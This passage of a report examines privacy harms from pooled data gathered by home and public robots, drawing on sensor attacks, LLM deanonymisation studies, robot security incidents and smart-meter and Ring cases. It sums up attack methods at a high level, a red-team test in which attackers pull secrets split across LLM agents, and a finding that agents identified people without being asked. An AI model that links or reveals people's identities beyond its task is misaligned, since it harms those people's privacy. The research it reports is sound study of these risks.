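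The recordings also exposed two overnight guests, whose phones showed when each arrived, roughly when they went to sleep, and that one was awake at four in the morning. The guests were in much the same position as a bystander recorded by someone else's robot. A vacuum with a labelled floor plan could make such inferences easier, because the plan would already identify the bedroom.

### Homes with more than one resident

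In a shared home, an observer may know what happened without knowing who did it. *TRACE* (2026) used a language model to infer activities from household sensors, including recordings from two homes with two residents each. When the residents' activities overlapped, it was unclear who had triggered each sensor. The researchers had to pick out periods when one resident was away to approximate a home with a single resident. Even then, studying, reading, listening to music and using the internet were hard to tell apart.

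Most research avoids the problem of telling residents apart by studying people who live alone. *Multi-Resident Data Association in Smart Homes via MDP Modeling and Behavior Cloning* (2026) cites a survey of 46 studies of health monitoring in smart homes. Only a small minority reported how accurately they could detect more than one person, and no clinical study using ambient sensors had specifically tested this in realistic shared homes. The earlier household example is an easy case because the woman lives alone. If she had a flatmate, a bedroom in use all day and a parcel taken in mid-morning might involve two people.

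A robot could supply information that these sensors lack. A motion sensor might show that somebody gets up every night at three, and a robot that recognises the residents could show that it is always the same person. Neither record alone would reveal whose sleep was disturbed. An experiment on this would be a good test of mosaic harm, since researchers could compare the accuracy of inferences from the motion sensor alone, the robot alone and both together.

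### Speech from lidar and pictures from maps

Two older experiments are often relevant to worries about household robots, but both concern what a single source can reveal. In *Spying with Your Robot Vacuum Cleaner*, Sami, Dai and colleagues (2020) turned a vacuum's lidar into a crude microphone, which they called LidarPhone. Sound makes nearby objects such as bins and plastic bags vibrate slightly, which changes the laser light they reflect.

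A vacuum's lidar normally spins about five times a second, so it measures any one spot far too rarely to pick up sound. The researchers assumed that an attacker had hacked the robot and stopped the lidar from spinning, so that it measured one spot 1,800 times a second. This was still too slow to produce intelligible speech, so they trained software to choose the most likely spoken digit from a list, and it was right about 91% of the time. It also recognised music from television programmes about 90% of the time.

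At 91% accuracy per digit, and with independent errors, the software would get all 16 digits of a card number right only about 22% of the time. The sounds also came from a computer speaker or a television soundbar, not from people talking in the room. The attack works only if the lidar stops spinning, which is the more important limit for pooled data because ordinary navigation logs would not contain enough measurements to recover speech, however many a company combined. Later work, including a study by Ulsmåg and colleagues, has looked at what an eavesdropper can learn from a vacuum without taking control of it.

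The other experiment concerned the maps that some devices use to locate themselves. The device compares its camera's view with a stored cloud of three-dimensional points. Each point can include its colour and a descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises the patch of image around it. Developers usually delete the original photographs to protect privacy. *Revealing Scenes by Inverting Structure from Motion Reconstructions* (Pittaluga, Koppal and colleagues, 2019) showed that software could recreate detailed colour images from the remaining data.

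The software first projected the points onto a flat image, as they would appear from a chosen position. One neural network removed points that a wall or piece of furniture should have hidden, a second produced a rough picture, and a third sharpened it. The researchers trained the networks on hundreds of indoor and outdoor scenes and tested them on others. The software could also produce views from new positions, in effect a virtual tour of someone's home.

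Pittaluga and colleagues compared different kinds of information in a map and found that the attack worked even when the points had descriptors but no colours. They did not compare one robot's map with maps pooled from several robots. A second map might fill in a hidden corner, but the first could already have exposed most of the room. The result applies mainly to robots that navigate by camera, because a lidar vacuum's flat floor plan has no descriptors.

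Many robots can now expose a room more simply, by sending images to an outside service for analysis. *SoK* (2026), a review of robots powered by large AI models, describes work by Antonazzi and colleagues showing that such a service may receive sensitive parts of a scene that it does not need for detecting objects. Encrypting the connection does not prevent this, since the service needs the unencrypted image to analyze it. If a vision model detects a box of medicine in the background, it may infer an illness. That harm, like the one from the leaked bathroom photograph, would come from a single record.

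### What language models can infer from text

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, cite earlier work in which language models inferred people's location, gender and political leaning from ordinary text. For their own experiment, they took search histories that AOL had released in 2006 without users' names, removed those in which people had searched for their own names, and gave an AI agent 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests.

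The agent first inferred a rough profile of each person, such as their likely job and location, then searched the web for someone who fitted. Ko and colleagues could confirm ten identities. No single search had identified these people, so the agent had to combine their search histories with public records to name them. This linked each person to their searches about health, debt or family trouble.

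The researchers picked histories with plenty of clues, so 10 out of 40 is not an estimate of the risk to a typical user. When applied to 30 conversations from ChatGPT logs, the same approach confirmed only one identity.

A skilled investigator could find many of the same clues, but an AI agent costs less. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) paid $1 to $4 per profile for an agent to identify users of the forum Hacker News. The agent named 67% of 338 people, and 90% of its answers were right. These people had once linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. Still, at a few dollars per profile, somebody could plausibly investigate every household in a pool instead of a few suspects.

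### Secrets split between AI agents

The experiment that comes closest to the definition of a mosaic harm used AI agents rather than robots. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) divided invented records among several agents so that no single agent held enough to reveal a secret. In one scenario, the first agent holds the names that match customer numbers, the second holds each customer's purchases, and the third holds insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and concludes that he is worried about his heart.

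Patil and colleagues used 119 such scenarios, some with a harmless conclusion and some with a sensitive one. When the agents simply reasoned step by step about each question, the attacker usually got the secret from two of the three models tested, but not from GPT-5:

| Model answering the questions | Sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% |
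| GPT-5 | 71% |

Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro seldom detected the danger, probably because each answer looked harmless on its own. When the agents shared their question histories and any one of them could veto an answer, the attacker failed in 86% to 90% of sensitive scenarios. About a third of harmless requests also failed, slightly fewer than without the veto. Competing robot companies would be unlikely to share such histories, and sharing them would create another pool of data.

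By design, no single agent's records in this experiment could reveal the secret, so any successful attack had to combine records from several agents. The experiment is convincing evidence about whether AI agents will disclose those records, but it cannot show how often real companies hold records that can be combined so easily. The researchers also gave the attacker a correct plan for which questions to ask, so the results are closer to a worst case than a typical one.

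The measure of success is also a problem, because the researchers wrote the scenario and decided that the worrying explanation was correct. John might have bought the monitor for his father. A test on real households would need to check the conclusions against what was happening there.

### Automated linking

The agents that Patil and colleagues tested held records with matching customer numbers. A vacuum maker and a taxi company may have no number in common, so somebody would have to link their records before inferring anything from the combined data. AI agents are increasingly able to link such records too.

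Each task in a test by Ko and colleagues included two tables of ten records. Exactly one person appeared in both, under different labels, and neither table alone was enough to find the match. The tasks most relevant to robots used times and places, such as when people started work and when they entered a restricted area. When asked to find the match, GPT-5 succeeded in 18 of 20 such tasks and Claude 4.5 in 17.

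The agents also sometimes linked people when nobody had asked them to. Given the same tables and a request for ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 14 of the 20 tasks and GPT-5 did so in five. An employee who asked an AI agent why deliveries were late might get back the name of a customer who is never home. However, the tables were tiny and, unlike a city's records, contained no people similar enough to confuse the agent.

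Larger experiments show how much extra clues help. Ko and colleagues gave an agent a few slightly altered film ratings from one of 1,000 Netflix users and asked it to identify that user from the full set of ratings. GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time with two ratings and 99% with eight. An older program designed for the task identified the right user 56% to 60% of the time with two ratings, and the agent's advantage over it was greatest when few ratings were available.

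Lermen and colleagues tried the harder task of matching what nearly 10,000 Reddit users wrote about films in one forum to what they wrote in others. They set the software to answer only when it was confident enough to be right 90% of the time. It matched 3% of the people who had mentioned just one film in both places, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Some of that gain may have come from the longer reviews of people who post a lot. The Netflix result doesn't have this problem, because the researchers in that study chose how many ratings to reveal.

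Both experiments support the idea that weak clues reveal much more when combined, but the numbers would be different for robots. Far more households receive a parcel at eleven in the morning than viewers give an obscure film two stars, so robot logs would probably need more overlap to give the same result.

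## What deployed home and public robots record, send and hand over

Most of the experiments so far took place in laboratories or used data from other kinds of device. Evidence about robots already in use comes from security researchers, company policies, news reports and lawsuits. Some of it shows only collection, meaning that a robot recorded or sent data about people or their homes, and some also shows pooling. The most serious finding would be proof that pooling had caused a mosaic harm.

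None of the fifteen items in the table shows proven harm from pooling. Nine show only collection and five show pooling. The remaining item is a pair of lawsuits alleging pooling, which both companies are contesting.

| Item | Who obtained the data | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Smart devices on home networks (2023) | App makers and other companies | Pooling, though not of robot data |
| Unitree G1 humanoid's status reports (2025) | The manufacturer | Collection |
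| Tau Robotics' home cleaning visits (2026) | The cleaning company and a contractor | Pooling |
| Roomba test images (2022) | Contractors and their online groups | Pooling |
| Ecovacs vacuum intrusions (2024) | Intruders | Collection |
| Vacuum flaws reported in South Korea (2025) | Nobody, as far as is known | Collection |
| DJI Romo vacuum flaw (2026) | A customer | Pooling |
| Waymo video of a Los Angeles hit-and-run (2025) | Police | Collection |
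| Waymo stop in San Mateo (2026) | Waymo, which called the police | Collection |
| Waymo video of hit-and-runs near Phoenix (2026) | Waymo, but often not the police | Collection |
| Tesla robotaxis' road video | Tesla | Pooling |
| Robot.com delivery robots' video | The company | Collection |
| Knightscope security robots' video | The robots' operators | Collection |
| Serve delivery robot's video of a theft (2023) | Police | Collection |
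| Lawsuits against Coco and Serve (2026) | Companies that train AI, allegedly | Pooling, alleged |

The lack of a proven case is weak evidence that harm from pooled data is rare. If an insurer combined a vacuum's log with a taxi company's records and raised someone's premium, the customer would see only the higher premium. Journalists and courts find out more easily about harm that involves a shocking picture or a police stop, and those cases usually involve a single recording. Companies may also have had little reason to combine robot logs so far.

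### What devices reveal on a home network

*In the Room Where It Happens* (Girish, Hu and colleagues, 2023) measured what smart devices reveal to one another on a home network. The researchers put 93 devices in a laboratory that resembled a studio flat, recorded five days of traffic with nobody there, and then triggered 7,191 interactions by app or voice. They also tested 2,335 Android apps in the laboratory and analysed data volunteers contributed from 13,487 devices in nearly 3,900 homes.

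Devices broadcast announcements on the network so that a phone or speaker can find and control them. Many of these announcements included the device's model and its hardware address, a number that can identify the same device for years. Some speakers broadcast names their owners had chosen, such as "Jane Doe's Kitchen Homepod". TP-Link devices sent the home's unencrypted latitude and longitude to other devices that queried them.

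Girish and colleagues found that some apps, and other companies' code inside them, collected details like these and sent them to remote servers. The apps bypassed the phone permissions that protect sensitive information such as the router's hardware address. That address can reveal where a home is, because routers rarely move and public databases list many of their locations. David Choffnes, one of the researchers, said in NYU's *New research reveals alarming privacy and security threats in Smart Homes* (2023) that companies generally do not tell consumers about this.

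The apps pooled data from several devices in a home. The study did not examine robots as a category, but a vacuum or humanoid on the home Wi-Fi could receive the same announcements. If two robot companies each stored the router's address, they could link their records to the same household without knowing anyone's name. The linking step in the earlier household example would then be nearly automatic for any robot that joins the home network, though not for a taxi outside.

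### A humanoid's reports to its manufacturer

For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a Unitree G1, a Chinese-made humanoid, and examined what it sent to the manufacturer's servers. He captured the robot's messages just before it encrypted them, for ten minutes on 9 September 2025. He works for Alias Robotics, which develops robot security software, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

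The robot connected to the servers within five seconds of starting up. Every five minutes, it reported its battery state, which way it was leaning, the torque and temperature of each joint, and which of its software services were running. If someone stopped the reporting software, the robot restarted it. Mayoral-Vilches found no privacy notice, consent request or way to opt out.

He concluded that owning a G1 was like installing a foreign intelligence platform, which goes well beyond what he captured. He reports that the robot sent data to the main server at 1.03 megabits per second, which would come to about 77 megabytes in ten minutes. But he also reports a ten-minute total of 187,378 bytes, or about 2.5 kilobits per second, some 400 times less. The lower rate is far too low for ordinary video.

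In *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter account of the work, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) acknowledge that they could not confirm that the G1 sent audio, video or maps to the servers. It had the sensors to record all three and software that could stream video to the cloud. They found that the sensor data travelled unencrypted over the local network, so anyone else on that network could intercept it. All G1s also used the same Bluetooth key, so an attacker who knew it could take over any unit within range.

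The status reports may matter more for a mosaic harm than the unconfirmed video. A robot that was always on would send one every five minutes, or 288 a day. The joint torque in these reports would probably show when the robot was lifting, walking or standing idle, and a few months of reports might reveal when the household was at home and using it. Nobody has tested that inference. The researchers captured traffic from one G1, which is evidence only that data was collected. But the server addresses were built into the robot's software, so other G1s probably send their reports to the same servers.

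### Cleaning visits that produce training data

In July 2026, the start-up Tau Robotics was offering selected applicants in San Francisco home cleaning by a humanoid robot for $30 an hour, according to ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026). A person steers the robot remotely with some help from AI. Tau usually sends two robots, each with its own operator, according to Maxam's *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (2026).

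The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) describes how Tau collects training data in return for its cleaning service. Cameras on the robot's head and wrists record the whole visit. Tau also stores depth measurements, data about the robot's own state and every movement the operator makes. A robot can learn a chore from these recordings because they match what the cameras recorded with what a skilled person did next. Tau openly tells customers that recording "is why the service is priced the way it is".

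Tau keeps the footage indefinitely unless the customer asks Tau to delete it. Its licence to use the footage is perpetual, even if the customer closes her account. Deleting footage cannot undo its effect on a model already trained on it. Tau does not blur faces before training.

Tau's terms include some protections. Tau keeps the microphones off and does not film bedrooms or bathrooms unless the customer opts in, and customers can put other areas off limits. It does not use face recognition, create face templates or sell the data. Live video goes only to operators inside Tau's facility, but the company can access stored video from elsewhere. An outside contractor labels the footage and can view but not download it.

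This is pooling by design, since footage from many homes trains the same AI. The customer has agreed to it, and Tau requires an adult to be at home throughout the visit, but bystanders such as a lodger or a friend may not have agreed.

When a customer books every week, Tau collects dated recordings of the same rooms, which could reveal more than a single visit would. They might show a cot appearing one month, or half the bookshelves emptied after a separation. There is no evidence that Tau looks for such changes, and its business depends on learning to clean. But another company that acquired the footage could look for them, as in the earlier scenario of the child's learning robot.

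Tau's service is still small, and CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) reports that experts expect wide adoption of home humanoids to take years. The Gadgeteer reports that a rival, Gatsby, said it had completed an autonomous clean in San Francisco for $150, and that another company, X Square Robot, has worked in Chinese homes for about $7 a visit. If footage is valuable enough to keep prices down, poorer households will have the strongest reason to accept being filmed.

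### Leaks and intrusions involving vacuums

The leaked Roomba picture mentioned at the start also came from a training set. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that development versions of the vacuum had taken pictures inside homes in 2020, including one of a woman on the toilet. The manufacturer, iRobot, had sent the images to Scale AI, which pays people to label pictures for training. Workers in Venezuela then posted screenshots in private online groups. iRobot said that these robots were never on sale and that the people who had them had agreed in writing to send video.

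iRobot had shared more than two million images with Scale AI, so this was certainly pooling, and it gave the workers access to pictures from many homes. But the harm to the woman came from one picture. The leak is also a reason to be cautious about Tau's promise that its contractor can only view footage, because that may not stop a worker from photographing the screen.

In 2024, intruders took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American homes, chased pets with them and shouted racist slurs through their speakers. Ecovacs told the Australian broadcaster ABC that it suspected someone had tried passwords stolen from other services. The intruders seem to have broken into customers' robots individually, and there is no sign that they combined data from different homes. The harm came from control over each victim's robot and its live camera.

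The clearest case of pooling involved the DJI Romo, a vacuum with a camera and microphone. In early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to steer his new Romo with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers and extracted its security token, which was supposed to prove that he owned that one vacuum. The servers instead treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026).

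*The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, a Verge article republished by Digitpatrox, describes what Azdoufal could obtain from the robots. Every three seconds, each robot sent its serial number, the rooms it was cleaning, how far it had travelled, the obstacles it had met and when it was returning to its charger. Azdoufal could also generate floor plans and estimate a robot's location from its internet address. He could watch and listen through the robots until DJI restricted that access, and says he tested this with a friend.

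Azdoufal demonstrated the flaw to a journalist, who gave him the serial number of a colleague's Romo. He correctly reported that the robot was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and within minutes he had an accurate plan of the colleague's home. Nine minutes into the demonstration, his laptop had catalogued 6,700 DJI devices and collected more than 100,000 messages.

That is about 15 messages per device, or less than a minute of activity at one message every three seconds. It was enough to show which room a robot was in but not to reveal a household's routine. Azdoufal made the flaw public, but someone who had quietly listened for three months could have collected cleaning times and floor plans from thousands of homes, which is the kind of log the household example requires.

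DJI told The Verge that it had found the problem itself in late January and fixed it with updates on 8 and 10 February. Azdoufal doubts that DJI found it independently. DJI had also told The Verge that the problem was solved, but about half an hour later Azdoufal showed the journalist thousands of robots still reporting. The company later admitted that the first update had not reached all its servers.

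DJI told The Verge that nearly all the unauthorised activity came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". In an undated post, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, the company says it found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. The two statements are compatible, but outsiders cannot check either without DJI's records. The Romo flaw exposed pooled data, but there are no known victims so far.

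Pooling made the Romo flaw worse by exposing thousands of homes at once, which is a strong argument against putting so much data behind one login. But spying on a family through its vacuum's camera would not be a mosaic harm.

The incident also shows the limits of two common assurances. DJI pointed out that the robots had always encrypted their messages to its servers. Azdoufal received the messages as an apparently authorised user, so the encryption did not stop him. DJI also said that it kept Romo data, including data from Europe, on Amazon's servers in the United States. Kevin Finisterre, who also worked on the G1 study, replied that this would not prevent DJI employees in China from accessing it.

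DJI paid a researcher $30,000 for one discovery and by late February had fixed a separate flaw that let people view video without the robot's PIN, according to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026). In September it launched the Romo 2 with an emphasis on privacy (Campbell, *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy*, 2026).

In 2025, South Korean government agencies reported that hackers could watch live video from Dreame's X50 Ultra robot vacuum and steal photographs from an Ecovacs model and a Narwal model. Vacuums from Samsung and LG did well in the same review, and one from Roborock did acceptably. The findings concern particular models, and the agencies did not report that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. The good results suggest that a vacuum can have a camera without giving strangers access to it.

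### Robotaxi footage and the police

Waymo's robotaxis have microphones and as many as 29 cameras, according to Neuman (2026), in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*. Police in Los Angeles used video from one of the cars to investigate a hit-and-run in 2025. Critics said this turned the company's cars into a mobile surveillance platform. During protests against immigration raids in the city that year, demonstrators vandalised Waymos, apparently because they feared that police would use the recordings, though there is no evidence that police did.

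In the hit-and-run case, one car had a clear view of one crime. A mobile surveillance platform would involve broader requests, such as police asking for every recording of a particular person or of everyone who passed a building. Waymo's fleet could make such a search possible, but police are not known to have carried one out.

Waymo called the police in San Mateo, California, on 6 July 2026 about two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking in one of its cars and firing toy water-bead guns out of it (Police1, *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police*, 2026). Police say Waymo's systems detected the behaviour and the company then disabled the car. The car stayed in a car park until officers arrived.

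Police had received a report of a firearm, so they treated the stop as high-risk. Their Facebook post began, "Parents do you know where your teens are? @waymo does!" They released the teenagers to their parents and said charges would depend on the video from inside the car.

Neuman quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who compares Waymo's monitoring to a taxi driver watching passengers in the mirror. The comparison is fair for the decision to call the police, since a driver who thought a passenger had fired a gun would probably do the same. It is less convincing for ordinary rides, because a driver forgets most passengers and a company can keep the video. Irina Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, adds that people tend to feel they are in private when nobody else is in the car. The police learned about the teenagers from one vehicle on one day, so this case involves collecting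 data rather than pooling it.

The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) reports that most hit-and-runs involving Waymo's cars around Phoenix go unsolved. By November, police there were complaining that the company had not provided video they had repeatedly requested. Waymo told the Focal that it generally requires a warrant or court order because of privacy concerns. The missing video might not have solved these cases, but footage from the car that was hit would often be the best evidence.

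The next day, EconoTimes' *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process* (2026) reported a similar statement from Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. She said that Waymo considers giving police footage only in response to a formal legal request, such as a search warrant or court order, and that it reviews how much each request covers. This policy is consistent with the San Mateo stop, where Waymo contacted the police without waiting for a request. A passenger therefore has some protection when police seek footage, but much less when Waymo itself decides to report her.

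This protection is mostly Waymo's choice. *Chatrie* did not settle whether police need a warrant for robotaxi footage, so the company could start sharing it more freely with police, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. Google, which shares a parent company with Waymo, received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025 and disclosed something in more than 80% of them. Those figures combine Waymo with all of Google's platforms, so outsiders cannot tell from them how often Waymo handed over robotaxi video.

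Companies also use road video from their fleets to improve their software. According to Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*, the company links clips of safety events, which last up to 30 seconds, to the rider's account. It also uses exterior video to teach its cars to recognise things such as lane lines and traffic lights, and calls this video anonymous because it does not link it to the rider's account. That protects the rider, but a pedestrian's face, coat or walk could still identify her if someone ran recognition software on the footage. Tesla pools the video, but there is no evidence that it uses the video to recognise pedestrians.

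### Delivery and security robots

Delivery robots come closer to people than cars do and often stop at their doors. Robot.com's *Privacy Policy* says that its delivery robots collect images and video for navigation and mapping, and that the company does not keep recordings of any audio they capture. Knightscope, which makes security robots, says it keeps raw video on the robot for at most 30 days. Such a limit would have deleted most of a months-long trail, but it would not by itself delete clips already copied elsewhere. Both policies are the companies' own accounts of what they collect and keep.

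Police have used footage from a delivery robot. In 2023, 404 Media reported that Serve Robotics, which delivers for Uber Eats, had given Los Angeles police video from one of its robots after two men tried to steal the robot. The case ended in convictions. Emails obtained by 404 Media also showed that Serve was interested in working more closely with the police. Serve was the victim in this case, and anybody with a shop camera might have done the same. Nothing suggests that police combined the video with records from other robots.

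Serve and another delivery company, Coco Robotics, face a more serious accusation in proposed class actions filed in Cook County, Illinois, on 9 October 2026. Illinois law requires a company to get written consent before it collects scans of someone's face or hands. Oberoi describes the claims in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers' hands and face*. One plaintiff, Mitchell Breidinger, received a DoorDash order from a Coco robot in September 2025. The other, Barry Schain, received three Uber Eats orders from Serve robots.

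The plaintiffs allege that the robots' cameras and lidar measure faces and hands in three dimensions while customers unlock the compartment and collect their food. They say the robots also scan passersby on the pavement. According to the complaints, Coco shares data from its robots with OpenAI for training, and Serve licenses video and lidar data to other companies to train their own models. The plaintiffs want damages for each violation and court orders requiring the companies to comply with the law.

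Both companies deny breaking the law. Coco says the plaintiffs misunderstand its technology, and that it has not collected biometric data in Chicago and so cannot have shared any. Serve says its robots use their sensors to navigate safely, and that its systems do not identify people and are not designed to.

Despite these denials, the companies and the plaintiffs could agree about much of what the robots record. A robot that avoids people must measure where they are, and at close range its lidar may well capture the shape of a face or hand. Todt and colleagues found in the laboratory that lidar data can identify people when someone runs suitable software on it, whatever the reason for recording it. That applies even if the companies are right that they never turn the measurements into a profile of anyone. Whether a navigation recording counts as a scan under the Illinois law is a question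 for the court.

The allegation about sharing matters more for pooling, but the companies' replies address it less directly. Coco denies sharing biometric data, but that denial doesn't cover ordinary video. In its statement, Serve describes how it uses the data itself but not what it licenses to others.

If the plaintiffs are right about both the scans and the sharing, the data would be unusually easy to connect to names. A delivery company already knows who placed an order, so a scan of the person who unlocks the compartment could come with a likely name and address. Software could then search for that face among the people other robots had passed on the pavement. The plaintiffs do not appear to allege that anyone has done this.

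## Court and regulatory cases about smart-home data

The delivery robot lawsuits are new, but American courts and regulators have dealt for years with data from inside homes, including records from electricity meters, smart speakers and doorbell cameras. Months of meter readings can show when a household sleeps, even though a single reading reveals almost nothing, so judges have had to decide when accumulated records become invasive.

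### Naperville's electricity meters

The city of Naperville, Illinois, owns the utility that supplies its residents' electricity. With an $11 million federal grant, it began replacing meters that gave one total a month with smart meters that record use every 15 minutes. It keeps the readings for up to three years, or about 105,000 per home. Residents could ask for a meter without a wireless transmitter, but it collected the same data. A group of residents sued, arguing that the collection was an unreasonable search.

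In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit held that collecting smart-meter readings was a search, although the group that sued lost the case. The court relied on *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which police used a thermal imager to find that part of a house was unusually hot and concluded that someone was growing cannabis under lamps. The Supreme Court called that a search even though the imager showed no people or activity. The Seventh Circuit considered 15-minute meter readings at least as revealing. An observer would have to infer from them that somebody was asleep or cooking, but *Kyllo* had already rejected the argument that police can avoid the Fourth Amendment by inferring a fact instead of seeing it. That reasoning helps anyone claiming a mosaic harm, because such harms always depend on inference.

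Naperville also argued that residents had given up their privacy by choosing to buy electricity from the city. The judges replied that no third party was involved, because the city itself collected the data. They also doubted that people accept near-constant monitoring by having electricity at home, citing *Carpenter*, decided two months earlier.

The court nevertheless found the search reasonable. Utility staff collected the data to run the grid, nobody entered a home, and the city's rules barred the utility from giving customers' data to police without a warrant or court order. Smart meters also help a utility restore power faster, charge less when demand is low, and send out fewer meter readers.

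The judges warned that the result could change if a city took readings more often, or if police or officials outside the utility could get them more easily. Readings every few seconds could distinguish appliances that a single 15-minute reading cannot. For example, a 1.5-kilowatt kettle that runs for six minutes uses as much electricity as a 600-watt appliance that runs for all 15.

The ruling may also weaken with time. *Kyllo* covers only technology that is not in general public use, and Kerr (2018), in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes*, noted that collecting the data counts as a search at least until smart meters are in general public use. On this reasoning, people could lose protection from a device because it became popular.

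Franklin (2021), writing in the North Carolina Law Review, argues that the court understated how invasive the data is, and that a trained eye could learn even which film someone watched a year ago. The film example is doubtful for readings taken every 15 minutes. The ruling is not evidence of how well such inferences work, because the court did not measure what the readings reveal. The case never reached trial, so the judges had to accept the residents' allegations as true.

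### Screening whole postcodes in Sacramento

For more than a decade, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) in California helped police look for homes where people might be growing cannabis, giving them the kind of access to customer data that Naperville's rules prohibited. Several times a year, police asked SMUD to search its 650,000 customers' records for high monthly electricity use and to examine hourly readings for suspicious patterns. SMUD passed on more than 33,000 tips, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group that helped bring a lawsuit over the programme.

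High electricity use is weak evidence of a crime. Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) reports that SMUD's analysts admitted air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain it. Even so, SMUD's threshold for suspicion fell steadily from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014, which would have brought more ordinary homes under suspicion.

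Alfonso Nguyen, one of the plaintiffs, lives with his elderly mother and uses a wheelchair. In EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al*, he describes two visits from sheriff's deputies. On the first, a deputy without a warrant pushed his wheelchair aside and searched the house. On the second, deputies told him that SMUD had reported his electricity use, and one put a hand over his gun and called him a liar. Nguyen says nobody in his home has ever grown cannabis.

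The plaintiffs also alleged discrimination, saying that owners of Asian descent received more than 85% of the city's cannabis fines, that a SMUD analyst avoided searching a mostly white neighbourhood, and that a police official removed non-Asian names from one list.

In November 2025, Judge Shelleyanne Chang ruled that the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) had broken a state law requiring utilities to keep customers' data confidential. The law has an exception for ongoing investigations, but she held that regularly requesting data on whole postcodes, with no report of a crime, was not an investigation. The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), issued on 8 January, orders SMUD to stop giving police customer information by postcode unless there is an ongoing investigation.

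The victory was limited because Chang rejected the claim that the programme violated the search clause of California's constitution, and the city and its police chief won on every claim against them. EFF disagrees with her on the constitutional claim because SMUD was searching detailed data for the police and giving them its conclusions. The dispute again raises a version of the question of whom police have searched when software scans everyone's records and returns a few.

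### The Bates case in Arkansas

Investigators in Bentonville, Arkansas, used smart-home data in a more traditional way, to investigate a single death. In November 2015, Victor Collins died in his friend James Bates's hot tub after drinking at the house. The authorities ruled the death a homicide. They found signs of a struggle and a clean-up, and charged Bates with first-degree murder and tampering with evidence. Bates denied any involvement.

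News reports in December 2016 said the smart water meter had recorded about 140 gallons of use between one and three in the morning. This was consistent with the accusation, described in Neal's *Arkansas judge drops murder charge in Amazon Echo case*, that Bates had used a garden hose to wash blood off the hot tub and patio. But a meter cannot show who turned on a tap or why, and filling a hot tub also takes a lot of water.

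Investigators hoped that Bates's Amazon Echo, a smart speaker, had recorded conversations from that night. An Echo is supposed to record only after someone says its wake word, so at best it probably captured fragments. Amazon asked the court to block the demand, arguing that people's requests to the device and its responses are protected speech. Amazon dropped its objection once Bates agreed to the release, according to ABA Journal's *Judge orders Amazon to provide Echo recordings in double homicide case*, so the court never had to rule on that argument.

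Arkansas prosecutors charged Bates with murder in early 2016, about a year before Amazon handed over recordings from an Echo speaker, so the recordings cannot have been part of the original case for charging him. GBH's *Arkansas Prosecutors Drop Murder Case That Hinged on Evidence From Amazon Echo* (2017) nevertheless gives the speaker a large role.

On 29 November 2017, a judge dismissed the charges at the prosecutors' request. According to his order, quoted by Courthouse News, they made the request because the evidence "can support more than one reasonable conclusion". The meter data had made a clean-up more plausible, but neither it nor the Echo data established how Collins died. Bates sued the city, several detectives and others in 2019, and his lawyer later asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit for good.

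### The 2023 actions over Ring and Alexa

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against American companies for unfair or deceptive practices, whether or not a government search took place. In May 2023, it announced settlements over Amazon's camera company, Ring, and its voice assistant, Alexa.

According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), Ring at first let every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, watch and download any customer's videos. In the summer of 2017, one employee viewed thousands of recordings from at least 81 women, choosing cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". When a colleague reported him, a supervisor initially told her it was normal for an engineer to look at so many accounts. Another employee found a female co-worker's videos by looking up her email address.

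The FTC also said that between January 2019 and March 2020, attackers used stolen or guessed passwords to break into the accounts of more than 55,000 American customers. Some threatened families through the cameras' speakers or shouted racist slurs at children, much as intruders later did through Ecovacs vacuums.

Pooling made the spying easier because one employee could search thousands of homes by camera name. The camera names and email addresses served only as an index, which let the spies find the most intimate recordings without watching the rest. But the harm came from individual videos of bedrooms and bathrooms, so these were not mosaic harms.

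Ring agreed to set up a privacy and security programme and to pay $5.8 million for refunds, and the FTC later sent customers 117,044 payments averaging about $48. The FTC also required Ring to delete videos and face data from before 2018, along with any models and algorithms it had derived from the videos it reviewed unlawfully. A similar order could require the deletion of models trained on footage from Tau's cleaning robots.

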